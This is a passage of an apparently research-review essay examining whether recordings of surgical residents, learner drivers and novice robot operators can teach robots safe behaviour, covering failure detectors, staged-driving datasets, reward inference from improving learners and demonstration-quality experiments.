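As τ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the real image. A network learns to predict the direction of this change, x₁ − x₀, from the mixture, the last four images and the robot's next four commands. It trains only on successful demonstrations, so it learns which images normally follow a given set of commands.

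During an operation, the detector runs this process backward, following the learned directions from the image that actually appeared back to noise. An expected image should end up near the center of the noise distribution, while a surprising one, such as one showing an empty gripper after a command to lift the needle, should end up far away. The failure score is the squared distance from the center.

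The detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Huang and colleagues ran the robot until they had 19 successful runs, noted the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of the 19. If a new successful run is just like those 19, all 20 runs are equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This limit applies to a whole run, so it is far stricter than a 5% false-alarm rate for each two-second window.

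The method needed 250 demonstrations for each simulated task, 100 for each task on a real robot, and the 19 successful runs. A single operator provided all the demonstrations. Training required no failures, but Huang and colleagues had to collect some to test the detector. Of the 320 failed runs in their tests, 90 arose naturally. The researchers induced the other 230 by, for example, forcing the gripper open, pulling on the tissue or freezing the camera image.

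| Result | Camera on the instrument's wrist | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| All failures caught | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| Natural failures caught | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Induced failures caught | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 2 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The wrist camera's 2.5% false-alarm rate comes from only 80 runs, and a standard 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 8.7%. The lower scores for natural failures matter more, because a robot in use would produce this kind of failure. The choice of camera mattered even more. An endoscope's view is probably closer to the fixed camera's, so a robot without cameras on its instruments might miss most failures.

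With the wrist camera, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was under a tenth of a second when simulated blood covered the view, but 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place. A one-second delay may be short enough to stop a robot from pulling on tissue it no longer holds properly, but it is too long to prevent a fast slip of the needle.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with several others on the same failures. A version of Thompson and colleagues' disagreement signal caught 32.2% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. A general vision-language model that monitored the wrist-camera feed caught 17.8% and raised false alarms in 16.2%.

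### Would a detector of human errors work on a robot?

These studies don't show whether a detector that learned from people's errors would work on robots. Roodabeh and colleagues tested their detector only on people, and none of the methods that Huang and colleagues tested on robots had learned from people's errors.

Some errors, such as dropping a needle, should look much the same whether a resident or a robot makes them. A policy cloned from trainees would also reproduce some of their mistakes, so a detector built from those trainees' data would already have been trained on similar errors.

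Some robot errors have no close human equivalent. A robot may keep acting on a frozen image or continue smoothly with a task after losing its grip, while a person would probably stop. A robot's errors can also compound and take it into positions that no trainee reached. A detector that relies on the hesitant or repeated movements common in trainees' errors could miss errors that a robot makes without hesitating.

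There is better evidence that a model of normal human performance can transfer to a robot. Huang and colleagues' detector learned from a person's successful demonstrations and caught most of a robot's failures, at least when it used the wrist camera. But the robot's policy was trained on the same demonstrations, so its successful runs closely resembled them. Huang and colleagues also used the robot's runs to set the alarm threshold. A detector trained on residents might need the same adjustment before anyone could trust its alarms on a robot.

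### Staged bad driving

Driving researchers have likewise used examples of bad driving to test detectors. Oh, Lee and colleagues created the R3 dataset for *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* because existing datasets contained only safe, expert driving. R3 combines about 71 minutes of normal driving with about 34 minutes of dangerous driving in 369 staged situations, including near collisions and dangerous lane changes.

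The researchers staged the dangerous drives rather than recording learners' mistakes. They based the drives on common types of European accidents, planned the cars' paths in advance, and drove only the less risky versions at a test site. The recordings therefore show near collisions but may not show the misjudgments that lead to them.

Oh and colleagues tested two main signals of danger. The first rises when a network's several predictions of the driver's next action disagree. The second was reconstruction error, which Lee and colleagues also used as a sign of unfamiliar driving to discount bad demonstrations. The scores below give the probability that a random dangerous frame gets a higher danger signal than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

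| Hazard on a straight road | Disagreement, using five frames | Reconstruction error, using one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable driving | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Failing to keep in lane | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous lane change | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Dangerous overtaking | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Near collision | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Disagreement was better at detecting faults in the car's own motion, while reconstruction error was better at detecting dangers that involved other cars. Reconstruction error did worse than guessing on unstable driving, so a car would need both signals.

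Base rates also affect these results. Overtaking had the fewest dangerous frames of the five hazards. Its best score in the table is 0.85, but only about 25% of its alarms were right, averaged over the possible alarm thresholds.

### Simulators that can show a crash

Engineers use simulators to test a driving policy before it reaches the road. Some newer simulators are world models, which are networks that generate video of what would happen if the car took a given action. The training data for a world model trained only on good driving contains few examples of cars leaving the road, so when the model is given a dangerous turn, it may generate video in which the car stays safely in its lane. This would make a bad policy look better than it is.

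Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, addressed this by adding bad driving from CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. They combined 88,000 CARLA clips with about 4 million clips of real driving from the web and 85,000 clips from a dataset that included recorded actions. Some of the CARLA clips came from a competent driving program, and the rest came from one that chose its steering and speed at random.

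To measure the effect, the researchers trained a second version without the CARLA clips. Both versions generated videos for real drives from a dataset that neither had trained on, and the researchers measured how far the car's path in each video departed from the requested path. The error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them, a reduction of 27%. Real video scores 0.58 on this measure, presumably because software has to estimate the path from the images. The clips cut the error above 0.58 by more than half, from 0.60 to 0.28.

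Those were good drives, but for bad driving, Yang and colleagues asked people to compare videos. The participants most often chose the videos from the full version of ReSim as the most realistic and the most faithful to the requested path.

The researchers also used ReSim to choose between two driving planners in 300 difficult scenes where one planner failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each planner's proposed path, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, scored the videos. The car then took the path with the higher score.

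| How the path was chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Always using the better planner | 47.7 |
| Averaging the two planners | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim with CARLA clips | 74.1 |
| Always making the right choice | 94.2 |

The CARLA clips added 4.4 points, leaving 20 points of possible improvement. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from bad driving, because the reduced version left out the competent CARLA drives along with the random ones.

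Random steering covers many actions that experts avoid, but it does not closely resemble how learners drive. Learners make plausible mistakes, such as pulling out into a gap that is slightly too small, and other drivers respond to those mistakes. Recordings of learners could therefore provide training data for a simulator on situations that random steering rarely produces.

Building a simulator also requires less information than the other uses do. The data must show what the car did and what happened next, but not whether the action was a mistake, who was driving or how good the drive was. L2D's missing error labels and driver identifiers would therefore matter much less. Even the instructor's braking causes little confusion, because the car slows down the same way whoever presses the pedal. But that braking also prevents the crash, so the recordings would seldom show what happens when nobody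 brakes. Developers would still need a conventional simulator or real accident footage for those cases.

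## Do trainees improve steadily, and towards a safe goal?

A simulator can learn from a trainee's driving regardless of the trainee's goal, but inferring a goal from improvement depends on much more. Trainees have to get better from one recording to the next, because the observer treats each change as a step towards what they want. They also have to be getting better at what a safe machine should do, or the observer can infer their goal correctly and still give the machine the wrong one.

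### Gains in a day, losses over a month

In the six-month study, Sharon and colleagues compared the residents' last session before each month away from the robot with their first session after it. Like the earlier percentages, those below are converted from F statistics, so they show how consistent a change was, not how large.

| Change over the gap | Moving rings | Tying a knot | Suturing |
|---|---|---|---|
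| Time taken | Better (27%) | No clear change (2%) | No clear change (6%) |
| Distance the instruments traveled | Worse (29%) | No clear change (12%) | Worse (44%) |
| Speed of wrist rotation | Better (40%) | Better (32%) | Better (42%) |

In suturing, the residents' instruments took shorter paths over the three sessions around a shift (73% on the same measure), then longer ones again after the month away. An observer that compared the sessions before and after a gap would conclude that the residents valued roundabout movements.

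Wrist speed improved over the gap in all three tasks. Motor-learning researchers call improvement without practice offline learning. But the residents may just have been less tired, since the last session before the gap came after 26 hours on duty and the next was in the morning, when they were fresh. In the final month's ring task, wrist speed got worse from session to session, which could reflect fatigue, a plateau or both.

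Studies disagree about whether fatigue worsens trainees' performance. *Sleep Deprivation Adversely Impacts Resident Performance for Simulated Arthroscopy* found that residents did worse at simulated keyhole surgery on joints after a 24-hour shift. It also cites two studies, of 9 trainees and 20 novices, that found no difference after a shift or a sleepless night. Samples that small could easily miss a real effect, but with results this mixed, an observer has no standard way to correct for fatigue.

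Trainees may not follow the textbook learning curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Sharon and colleagues saw no clear plateau after six months, and *Robot-Assisted Surgical Training Over Several Days in a Virtual Surgical Environment* (2021) found none after four days of practice. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, describe three overlapping stages of learning, in which people first think through each step, then adapt what they know to varied conditions, and finally act without conscious effort. Most of the inference methods assume a single learning rule, which may not fit all three stages. Learners also take on harder conditions as they gain confidence, so their error rate can rise while their skill improves.

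Averages can also hide people who don't improve. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that about a third of the 42 teenagers in the Virginia study had few or no crashes and near-crashes. Another third had many for about six months and then improved rapidly. The remaining third had many throughout, so their recordings contained no improvement in safety to learn from.

### Faster, but touching the tower as much as before

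In *Video-Based Detection and Analysis of Errors in Robotic Surgical Training*, Kossowsky Lev, Sharon and colleagues (2025) went back to the videos of the ring task to add the missing measure of accuracy. The residents had to slide a ring along curved towers as quickly and with as few collisions as possible. A program labeled the frames in which a tower moved, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand.

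| Measure | Change over six months | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Time in contact with the task | Fell | 78% |
| Number of separate collisions | Fell | 48% |
| Share of time spent colliding | No clear change | Under 1% |

On average, the ring was touching a tower 61% to 66% of the time, depending on whether the session came before, during or after the hospital shift. All 18 residents became faster between their first and last visits. Twelve of them also spent a smaller share of the time colliding, while the other six spent a larger share.

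If a resident's time fell from 60 seconds to 30 and the ring was touching for 65% of the time in both cases, total contact would still fall from 39 seconds to 19.5. This makes the goal harder to infer, because a penalty for each second of contact would explain the progress about as well as a penalty for each second of any kind. The two penalties would lead a machine to act differently when it could avoid a collision by slowing down, and these averages don't show whether the residents would slow down.

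Nobody told the residents how they were doing, and Kossowsky Lev and colleagues suggest that busy doctors preferred to finish sooner. *Effect of Performance Feedback Timing on Motor Learning* (2025) similarly found that people who received no feedback on their errors in another ring-and-wire task got faster, but did not consistently get better at keeping the ring at the correct angle.

Grades can push trainees in the same direction. Of the six JIGSAWS scores that Hendricks and colleagues list, one covers time and motion and another covers flow, while only one covers respect for tissue. A resident could raise the total by moving more economically. *Robot-Assisted Surgical Training Over Several Days in a Virtual Surgical Environment* describes a better aim, which is to move quickly when little is at stake and slowly where an error could be catastrophic. A reward that penalizes time at a fixed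 rate can represent this aim only if it also includes the risk at each step.

### When the parent leaves the car

Learner drivers want to pass the driving test and satisfy the adult supervising them. Both incentives disappear once they have a license and drive alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani conclude that driver education prepares people well for the test, but find little evidence that it reduces crashes.

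Some of the habits trainees are taught fade with time. In a study that Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe, new drivers at first checked their mirrors and signaled more often than experienced adults, then gradually did so less. The researchers thought that the beginners had been following a routine and later learned to signal when other vehicles were present. If so, the change was partly sensible. But an observer whose data left out the other vehicles would see only that the drivers signaled less, and would infer that signaling was worth little.

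Trainees can also develop riskier habits. NEJM Journal Watch reports that teenagers' rate of risky maneuvers, such as hard stops and sharp turns, was similar to adults' while they had a learner's permit, but four times as high in the first three months of driving alone. *Speeding*, a road-safety page from DORI Saves Lives, cites two naturalistic studies in which teenagers' speeding increased over time, possibly because they grew more confident.

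The sensors used to measure the fourfold increase detect sudden movement, not the distance to the car ahead. A teenager who began following too closely would affect the figure only if they had to brake hard. The increase therefore doesn't show whether close following became more common.

### The rolling stop

Suppose a teenager rolls through 10% of stop signs with a parent in the car and, a few months later, 22% when driving alone. The log-ratio rule from the give-way example scores each action by how its share changed.

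| Action | With a parent | Alone | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fully | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Roll through | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

Rolling through stop signs gets the same score as slowing early and looking did at the give-way line, because the shares are the same. The calculation does not include safety, so it scores a spreading bad habit the same way as a spreading good one. If the trend continued for four more periods of the same length, the driver would roll through 92% of stop signs. A car that optimized the inferred reward would roll through all of them.

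The simpler methods do better here. A policy cloned from the later recordings would roll through 22% of stop signs, and one that always took the most common action would stop every time. More recordings wouldn't help the log-ratio rule, since they would only make the estimate of the same trend more precise.

The rule may correctly infer what the driver wants. A driver who has discovered that rolling stops save time and seldom lead to a fine may have come to prefer them. The inferred goal would then be correct but unsuitable for a car.

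But the driver may not have learned anything. Suppose the teenager values each action at Q(a) throughout, and the parent's approval or disapproval adds w(a). Under the Boltzmann model, the shares are proportional to exp(β(Q(a) + w(a))) with the parent present and exp(βQ(a)) without. Dividing the second by the first gives

ln(π₂(a) / π₁(a)) = −β w(a) + constant

Learning from a learner assumes that the reward stays the same while the behavior changes, but the reward can change when supervision ends. If the rule compares a teenager's driving before and after a parent stops supervising, the teenager's own values cancel out and leave the parent's opinion with its sign reversed. The rule then ranks highest whatever the parent objected to most.

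### Lack of skill and lack of care

Traffic psychologists separate deliberate violations from unintended mistakes. *Over-speeding trend across self-reported driving aberrant behaviors* links mistakes to driving skill and violations to a driver's style and motives. *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* adds a third category, lapses of attention or memory. Late braking can fit any of the three, since the driver may have misjudged the distance, deliberately taken a risk or been thinking about something else.

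In the Boltzmann model, the rate of late braking depends only on the product of two quantities: how reliably a driver acts on their goals (β) and how much they lose, by their own standards, when they brake late. Drivers who differ in both can therefore brake late equally often. Researchers can tell them apart by adding a known penalty, such as losing one point in a simulator for each late stop.

| Driver | β | Loss from braking late | Brakes late | Brakes late with the penalty |
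|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but unreliable | 0.5 | 4 | 12% | 8% |
| Reliable but careless | 2 | 1 | 12% | 2% |

A machine could safely adopt the careful driver's goal because it wouldn't have to copy that driver's unreliable execution. If it adopted the careless driver's goal, it could brake late whenever doing so gained more than one point.

Evidence from real learners suggests that the distinction matters. *Learner driver experience and teenagers crash risk* examined what predicted the time to a teenager's first crash after licensing. Teenagers who made more hard maneuvers during the learner period or were more thrill-seeking had higher crash rates, while those who made more driving errors had lower ones. Each additional 6.5 errors was associated with a 56% lower crash rate, although with only 49 crashes the plausible range is 14% to 78%. Perhaps the learners who made more errors had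 practiced in harder conditions. An engineer who took learners' errors as a sign of a dangerous goal would have wrongly expected these drivers to crash more.

A randomized trial of in-car feedback also suggests that motives matter. In *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, teenagers in the control group had 101.3 risky driving events per 1,000 miles, and those who received feedback alone had 106.3. When their parents also received training in how to talk to them about driving, the rate was 77.7, or 23% below the control group's. Feedback alone evidently wasn't enough. The parents may have taught some skills, but it seems more likely that they made their children care more about driving safely.

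Practice doesn't always fix inattention. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe a test-track experiment in which new drivers used a phone while approaching an intersection. The new drivers were more likely than experienced adults to run the red light, and they did no better after a year and an average of 3,000 miles of driving alone.

The residents' collisions are just as ambiguous. Kossowsky Lev and colleagues suggest that some residents may have started carefully and later put speed first. They may instead have been moving too fast to correct a collision in time.

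### What the second brake pedal hides

Supervisors affect a recording long before they touch the controls, because they keep giving the driver directions and warnings. Simons-Morton and Ehsani call this co-driving. NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* quotes the researcher Pnina Gershon as saying that teenagers can't learn some skills until they drive without their parents.

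When an instructor takes over, the recording can't show what the learner would have done. Suppose a learner approaches 100 hazards that require braking. The learner brakes first in 75 cases and the instructor in 25. In some of those 25 cases, the learner may have been about to brake. The share of hazards for which the learner would have braked in time could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 100%, and more recordings of the same kind won't narrow the range.

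Suppose a learner driver meets 100 hazards and brakes for 75, and the instructor brakes for the other 25. If the recording doesn't mark who braked, the learner seems to have braked for all 100. Deleting the takeovers still gives a perfect score, because the learner braked in all 75 remaining cases. Counting every takeover as the learner's failure gives 75%, which penalizes learners with nervous instructors. The same problem arises when a senior surgeon takes the instruments before the riskiest step, because the recording doesn't show how the resident would have handled it.

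Even a learner driver's actions before the instructor takes over are hard to interpret. A learner who trusts the instructor to brake has less reason to brake. An observer whose model left out the instructor would conclude that the learner cared little about stopping.

Partial help is easier to remove. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, taught novices to race in a simulator, with an automatic assistant sharing the controls:

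combined action = α × assistant's action + (1 − α) × student's action

If α is 0.8 and the car steers 8° when the assistant steers 10°, the student must have steered 0°. The combined steering looks nearly right although the student contributed nothing. Recovering the student's steering requires accurate records, because at this setting an error of half a degree in the assistant's recorded steering becomes an error of two degrees in the estimate of the student's. At α = 1, a complete takeover, the formula can't recover the student's action because it has no effect on the car.

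Srivastava and colleagues also had students drive without help, and compared their driving with and without help to choose which skill to teach next. An observer of trainees needs this comparison, but letting trainees drive without help is safe only where a crash does no harm.

### Knowing the best action but not the dangerous ones

Even if these problems were solved and the trainee improved steadily towards a safe goal without anyone intervening, the impossibility result by Abdel Sadek and colleagues would still limit what an observer could learn. An observer watching a no-regret learner is guaranteed to learn only which action is best, not how much worse the others are.

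This matters as soon as the best action becomes unavailable. A car approaches a stop sign on ice and can't stop in time. It can roll straight through or swerve onto the sidewalk. Consider two possible reward functions:

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Roll through | 0.8 | 0 |
| Swerve onto the sidewalk | 0 | 0.8 |

A driver who always stops could equally well be following either of two goals that would require opposite actions on ice. Similarly, watching a surgical resident learn to keep the needle away from a vessel doesn't show whether, after a slip, pulling the needle back would be worse than leaving it in place.

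"Best" here also means best by the learner's own standards. If a driver cares more about saving seconds than about stopping fully, the observer can reliably identify rolling through the stop sign as the best action.

### How the defenders reply

Defenders can answer the objection that trainees don't improve steadily by modeling the setbacks. The method of Ramponi and colleagues already allows for steps that make performance worse, and an observer could add terms for forgetting and tiredness. Giles and Chan found that a roughly correct model of learning was usually good enough. When their observer wrongly assumed that the demonstrator wasn't learning, the earliest attempts caused the most trouble. Engineers who can't model the learning could therefore let people practice before recording them. This would avoid the error, but the recordings would miss much of the learning that the method is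 supposed to use.

Some trainees become safer as well as faster. Young medical professionals in *Learning curve for proficiency with a robotic microsurgical system* quickly reduced both their times and their collisions. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, start from the finding that new drivers' crash risk falls over that period. The drivers they interviewed reported changes in both skill and thrill-seeking.

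But according to eDriving, the 90 teenagers whom Gershon and colleagues followed showed no decline in crashes and near-crashes over their first year of driving alone, and only a modest decline in risky driving. Near-crashes are far more common than crashes, so the two findings may reflect different things.

Simons-Morton and Ehsani say that virtually every driver eventually becomes reasonably safe. A defender could therefore argue that learners do improve towards safe driving over a long enough period. But if the observer has to wait until the learner drives safely, it could study the safe driving directly, which makes the case for watching the improvement much weaker.

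The reply to the impossibility result is that people keep making occasional mistakes, and these mistakes let an observer recover the relative values of actions from a Boltzmann learner. But to learn the relative value of tearing a vessel or hitting a pedestrian this way, the observer would need a record of trainees doing so.

A more modest version of the method seems easier to defend. Engineers could infer good technique, such as how to angle a needle, from how trainees improve, and set the limits on harm using rules or experts' judgments. The safe goal would then come mostly from sources other than the trainees' recordings.

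### What data would settle the matter

People's true reward is unknown, but an experiment could assign them one. Researchers might pay trainees according to their scores, without telling the observer how the scores are calculated. One group would lose one point per second and ten per collision, and another would lose one point for each. If the observer could recover the ten-to-one ratio from the first group's improvement and the one-to-one ratio from the second's, the method would have passed its first real test on people. Repeating the sessions with and without a supervisor would show how much the supervisor's presence distorts the recovered ratios.

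The trainees would need many attempts. *Learning curve for proficiency with a robotic microsurgical system* cites a study in which medical students practiced joining the bladder to the urethra and first did so safely after an average of 74 attempts. Each resident in the six-month study had 18 attempts.

Researchers can still use that study's data to answer part of the question. Sharon and colleagues published their paper in a journal in November 2025, and Kossowsky Lev and colleagues say the recordings have been released and have posted their collision labels. Besides the scans of the sutured pads, the dataset includes fatigue questionnaires and fitness-band readings, which could help separate tiredness from forgetting.

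The most useful driving recordings would follow the same people from their permit into months of driving alone, and would mark who pressed each pedal. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a trial designed to follow 999 learners aged 16 and 17 until six months after licensing, with crash risk as a main outcome. Crash counts would show whether the learners became safer. To infer what they were trying to do, researchers would also need their speed, their distance to other cars and their view of the road at each stop sign, including the ones where nothing went wrong.

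## Does trainee data make the resulting machine safer?

Trainee recordings might make a machine safer even if they reveal little about a safe goal, because they include situations that experts avoid. They might also make it more dangerous by teaching it mistakes. Researchers could test this by training the same policy on expert, trainee and mixed recordings and counting the harm each version causes when it acts. A search of preprints found no such comparison in surgery or driving, and none that used L2D or SurgSync. In driving, Choi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues ran the closest tests, but with simulated bad drivers. The best evidence from human demonstrators of different skill comes from studies of robots that handle nuts, cans and mugs.

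### The same recordings helped one policy and hurt another

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected the nut-and-rod demonstrations that Beliaev and colleagues later used to test ILEED. Mandlekar's team tested ordinary behavioral cloning, which doesn't remember recent steps, as well as the version with memory that was later compared with ILEED.

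| Training data | Cloning without memory | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from the worse operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Both (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the worse operators' recordings helped the policy with memory but cut the success rate of the one without memory by 12 percentage points. The value of a novice's recordings therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the novice. Memory may help because a policy with access to its recent steps can keep to one operator's way of doing the task.

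More expert recordings would have been better still. Cloning with memory reached 84% with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, compared with 73% with the mixed set of 200. Some of that difference may come from one person's consistency. Each group had only two people, so the other differences could reflect individuals more than skill.

Knowing which attempts failed did not help either. In another test, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, throwing a can out of the bin in the failures. Cloning with memory, which copied successes and failures alike, placed the can correctly 70% of the time. Two reinforcement learning methods that received a reward for each success did so 45% and 6% of the time.

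### Novices' successes were worth less than experts'

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, 18 novices and 4 experts controlled a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box. The experts succeeded in 90% of attempts, and novices with the same view of the hand succeeded in 53%. The researchers discarded the failures and trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. The differences they published imply that the policies had the following success rates within 20 seconds.

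| What the policy observes | Trained on novices | Trained on experts |
|---|---|---|
| A 3D scan of the scene and the robot's joint positions | 48% | 62% |
| The positions of points on the hand and mug | 56% | 70% |

The training data contained no failed attempts, so the policies can't have copied any. But the novices' successful attempts were clumsier than the experts'. Novices moved the hand an average of 2.01 meters per attempt, compared with 1.55 for experts, and were less consistent from one attempt to the next. Keeping only successful attempts therefore leaves much of the difference in skill.

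Success depended on more than skill. Another group of novices saw the hand as a set of dots, with the thumb and index finger highlighted. For policies trained on their recordings, switching from the 3D scan to the points raised success from 46% to 57%. On a physical robot, policies trained on the three novice groups' recordings succeeded in five, six and seven of ten trials, and the experts' policy succeeded in six. Ten trials are too few to detect a 14-point difference.

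Novices may do better at correcting a policy than at demonstrating a task. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience supervised a robot hanging mugs, in three rounds of 25 attempts each. From the first round to the third, the cumulative share of interventions fell from 16% to 12% for one operator, from 35% to 20% for another and from 16% to 15% for the last. If the attempts were equally long, the shares for the last two rounds alone were about 10%, 13% and 14%, so the operator who intervened most at first ended close to the others. However, an operator who doesn't recognize danger will also intervene less.

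None of these experiments measured harm. A robot that knocks the mug off the table and one that runs out of time both count as failures.

### What Open-H-Embodiment records about skill

Open-H-Embodiment, the surgical collection that includes part of SurgSync, contains 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions. Each of its 119 datasets includes a description of the operator's skill, such as expert surgeon or machine-learning researcher, but Nelson and colleagues don't break down any of their results by skill. They also say that most of the recordings show successful attempts.

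One part of the collection is nearly suitable for a comparison. It contains simulated gallbladder removals, with 6.7 hours by experts and about 9 hours by non-experts, including small separate sets of failures and recoveries. But Nelson and colleagues trained their model, GR00T-H, on 601 hours of only real-world recordings from the collection. SurgSync, which does label its novices, supplied 0.7% of the training mix.

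GR00T-H completed 5 full sutures in 20 attempts on the silicone pad (25%) and its rivals completed none, but this is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 9% to 49%, and if GR00T-H and any one rival were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The evidence from separate subtasks is stronger. After the same further training on six hours of suturing, GR00T-H averaged about 73% success, while the model it was built on, which had no earlier surgical training, averaged 37%. On pork belly, GR00T-H averaged 64% over the 29 steps, but its results varied widely by step. It succeeded every time at picking up the needle and at three knot-tying steps, but made one of the two cuts in only two of ten trials and the other in only three.

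These results support training on more surgical data but don't show whose data to use. The six hours of suturing included recoveries, but Nelson and colleagues didn't test a version without them.

Even the label "expert" needs checking. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which presents a video simulator for testing surgical policies, attributes its recordings to expert operators, but they include the pig-gallbladder demonstrations used to train SRT-H, which were performed by research assistants rather than surgeons.

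### Better predictions, more dangerous robots

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* gives strong evidence against judging a dataset by how accurately a policy trained on it predicts recordings left out of its training. Engineers might use this shortcut when they can't run many robot trials. The researchers wanted two robot arms to remove a rabbit's appendix. They trained 31 policy designs on surgeons' recordings and ran each design 16 times in a simulator.

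The main safety measure was how far the instrument's shaft strayed from its entry point at the trocar, the tube through which it enters the abdomen. If the distance exceeded 10 millimeters, the run ended as a violation. A run counted as a full approach if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on tissue without a violation. Five of the designs differed only in how much of their image-processing network the researchers retrained.

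| Blocks of the network retrained | Prediction error | Trocar violations | Full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Prediction error fell with each additional block retrained, while violations rose from 6% to 69%. With 16 runs per design, each percentage is rough, but chance would very rarely produce a difference this large between the top and bottom rows. The error is an average over situations that surgeons recorded, so it doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift.

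Another test kept the design but left a timing error in the training data. The recorder registered an instrument's depth about a third of a second later than its angle, and the researchers normally corrected for the delay. When they trained on the uncorrected recordings, prediction error improved from 0.148 to 0.138, but the share of runs in which the robot lifted the appendix without a violation fell from 81% to 19%. The violation rate stayed at 19%.

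Faulty data can be easier to predict than good data. This is a particular problem with trainees, because a habit they all share is highly predictable. If every learner driver brakes late, a policy that brakes late will have a low prediction error on other learners' recordings.

When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error, its success rate was 10% to 100% lower than the best version's. Nelson and colleagues also call prediction error a poor guide to a policy's performance, and they used Cosmos-Surg-dVRK to screen versions of GR00T-H before testing them on a robot.

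Counting only violations would also be misleading, because a robot that does nothing commits none. In the appendix simulator, GR00T-H had violations in only 12% of runs but never completed the approach. The researchers therefore chose the design that completed the approach most often and retrained it on 849 recordings from four live rabbits. It completed the operation in three of four other rabbits, with a surgeon indicating each phase. In the fourth, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act. The appendectomy study did not vary the demonstrators' skill, so it can't show how a robot trained on trainee recordings would have performed.

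### Learning from surgical videos with estimated motions

Less accurate recordings are sometimes more useful than accurate ones. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on recordings made with artificial tissue, then added surgical videos that had no record of how the instruments moved. Software estimated the motion from the images, with average position errors of 6.3 millimeters for a needle driver and 9.5 millimeters for scissors. The results below are averages over several policies, each tested 20 times per setting.

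| Task and test setting | Artificial tissue only | With surgical videos |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle, suture pad | 82% | 80% |
| Picking up a needle, pig liver and gallbladder | 21% | 50% |
| Picking up a needle, chicken with fake blood | 14% | 28% |
| Cutting, artificial gallbladder | 70% | 73% |
| Cutting, pig gallbladder | 12% | 53% |
| Cutting, pig gallbladder with unusual or poorly exposed anatomy | 17% | 40% |

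The videos helped for reasons beyond the amount of data they added. When the researchers instead doubled the number of needle recordings on artificial tissue, average success on the pig organs fell from 18% to 8%. The videos raised success at picking up a needle from real tissue by 16.7 points when they included the estimated motions, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers set all the motions to zero.

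This is encouraging for trainee data because it shows that a policy can benefit from imprecise actions if they come from realistic scenes. The cutting videos came from ImitateCholec, so the largest gain relied on recordings by research assistants. Chen and colleagues don't report how skilled the people in the needle videos were.

But errors in software estimates may be more like random slips, which partly cancel out, than like the habits trainees share. The success rates are also weak evidence about safety, since the robot could fail a trial either by endangering tissue or by running out of time.

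### Do trainees and robots get into the same trouble?

Trainee recordings are most likely to improve safety if trainees get into the same kinds of trouble as robots and then recover. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes robot failures in enough detail to examine this. The robot does an assistant's job, grasping the loose thread after each stitch and pulling it tight. One person recorded 160 demonstrations, and the researchers tested four kinds of policy 20 times each.

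The policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of tests. Of their 29 failures, 21 were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it, and 8 were misses to one side. Adding demonstrations mostly eliminated a third kind of failure, in which the arm didn't start, drifted away or kept repeating the same motion. The researchers suspect that depth errors persisted because the cameras provide too little information about distance. When they removed the side camera, depth errors rose to between 40% and 65% of tests.

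Trainees misjudge depth too, which is why LASANA's raters score depth perception. The trainees' recordings probably contain many missed grasps and retries, and a robot could learn from these to open the gripper, back away and try again. The recordings wouldn't help the robot see how far away the thread is. It would also have to notice that it had missed, which is difficult with a thin thread that barely stands out from its background.

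Trainee and robot errors may be more alike when the error is choosing the wrong target. Chen and colleagues saw robots trained only on artificial tissue approach the wrong tube on a real gallbladder. A resident could make the same mistake, and a recording in which the resident or a supervisor notices it before cutting would be valuable training data.

Other robot failures have little to do with trainees' behavior. When Wang and colleagues removed the blue surgical drape and changed the background, one policy failed to make a coherent attempt in 90% of tests. A resident would hardly notice the change. Fixing this requires recordings with more varied backgrounds, whether trainees or experts make them.

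The cause of GR00T-H's trouble with cutting is less clear. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the motion is too quick and precise for the model. More examples of cutting might help, but JIGSAWS, the surgical dataset with the most detailed error labels, has no cutting task.

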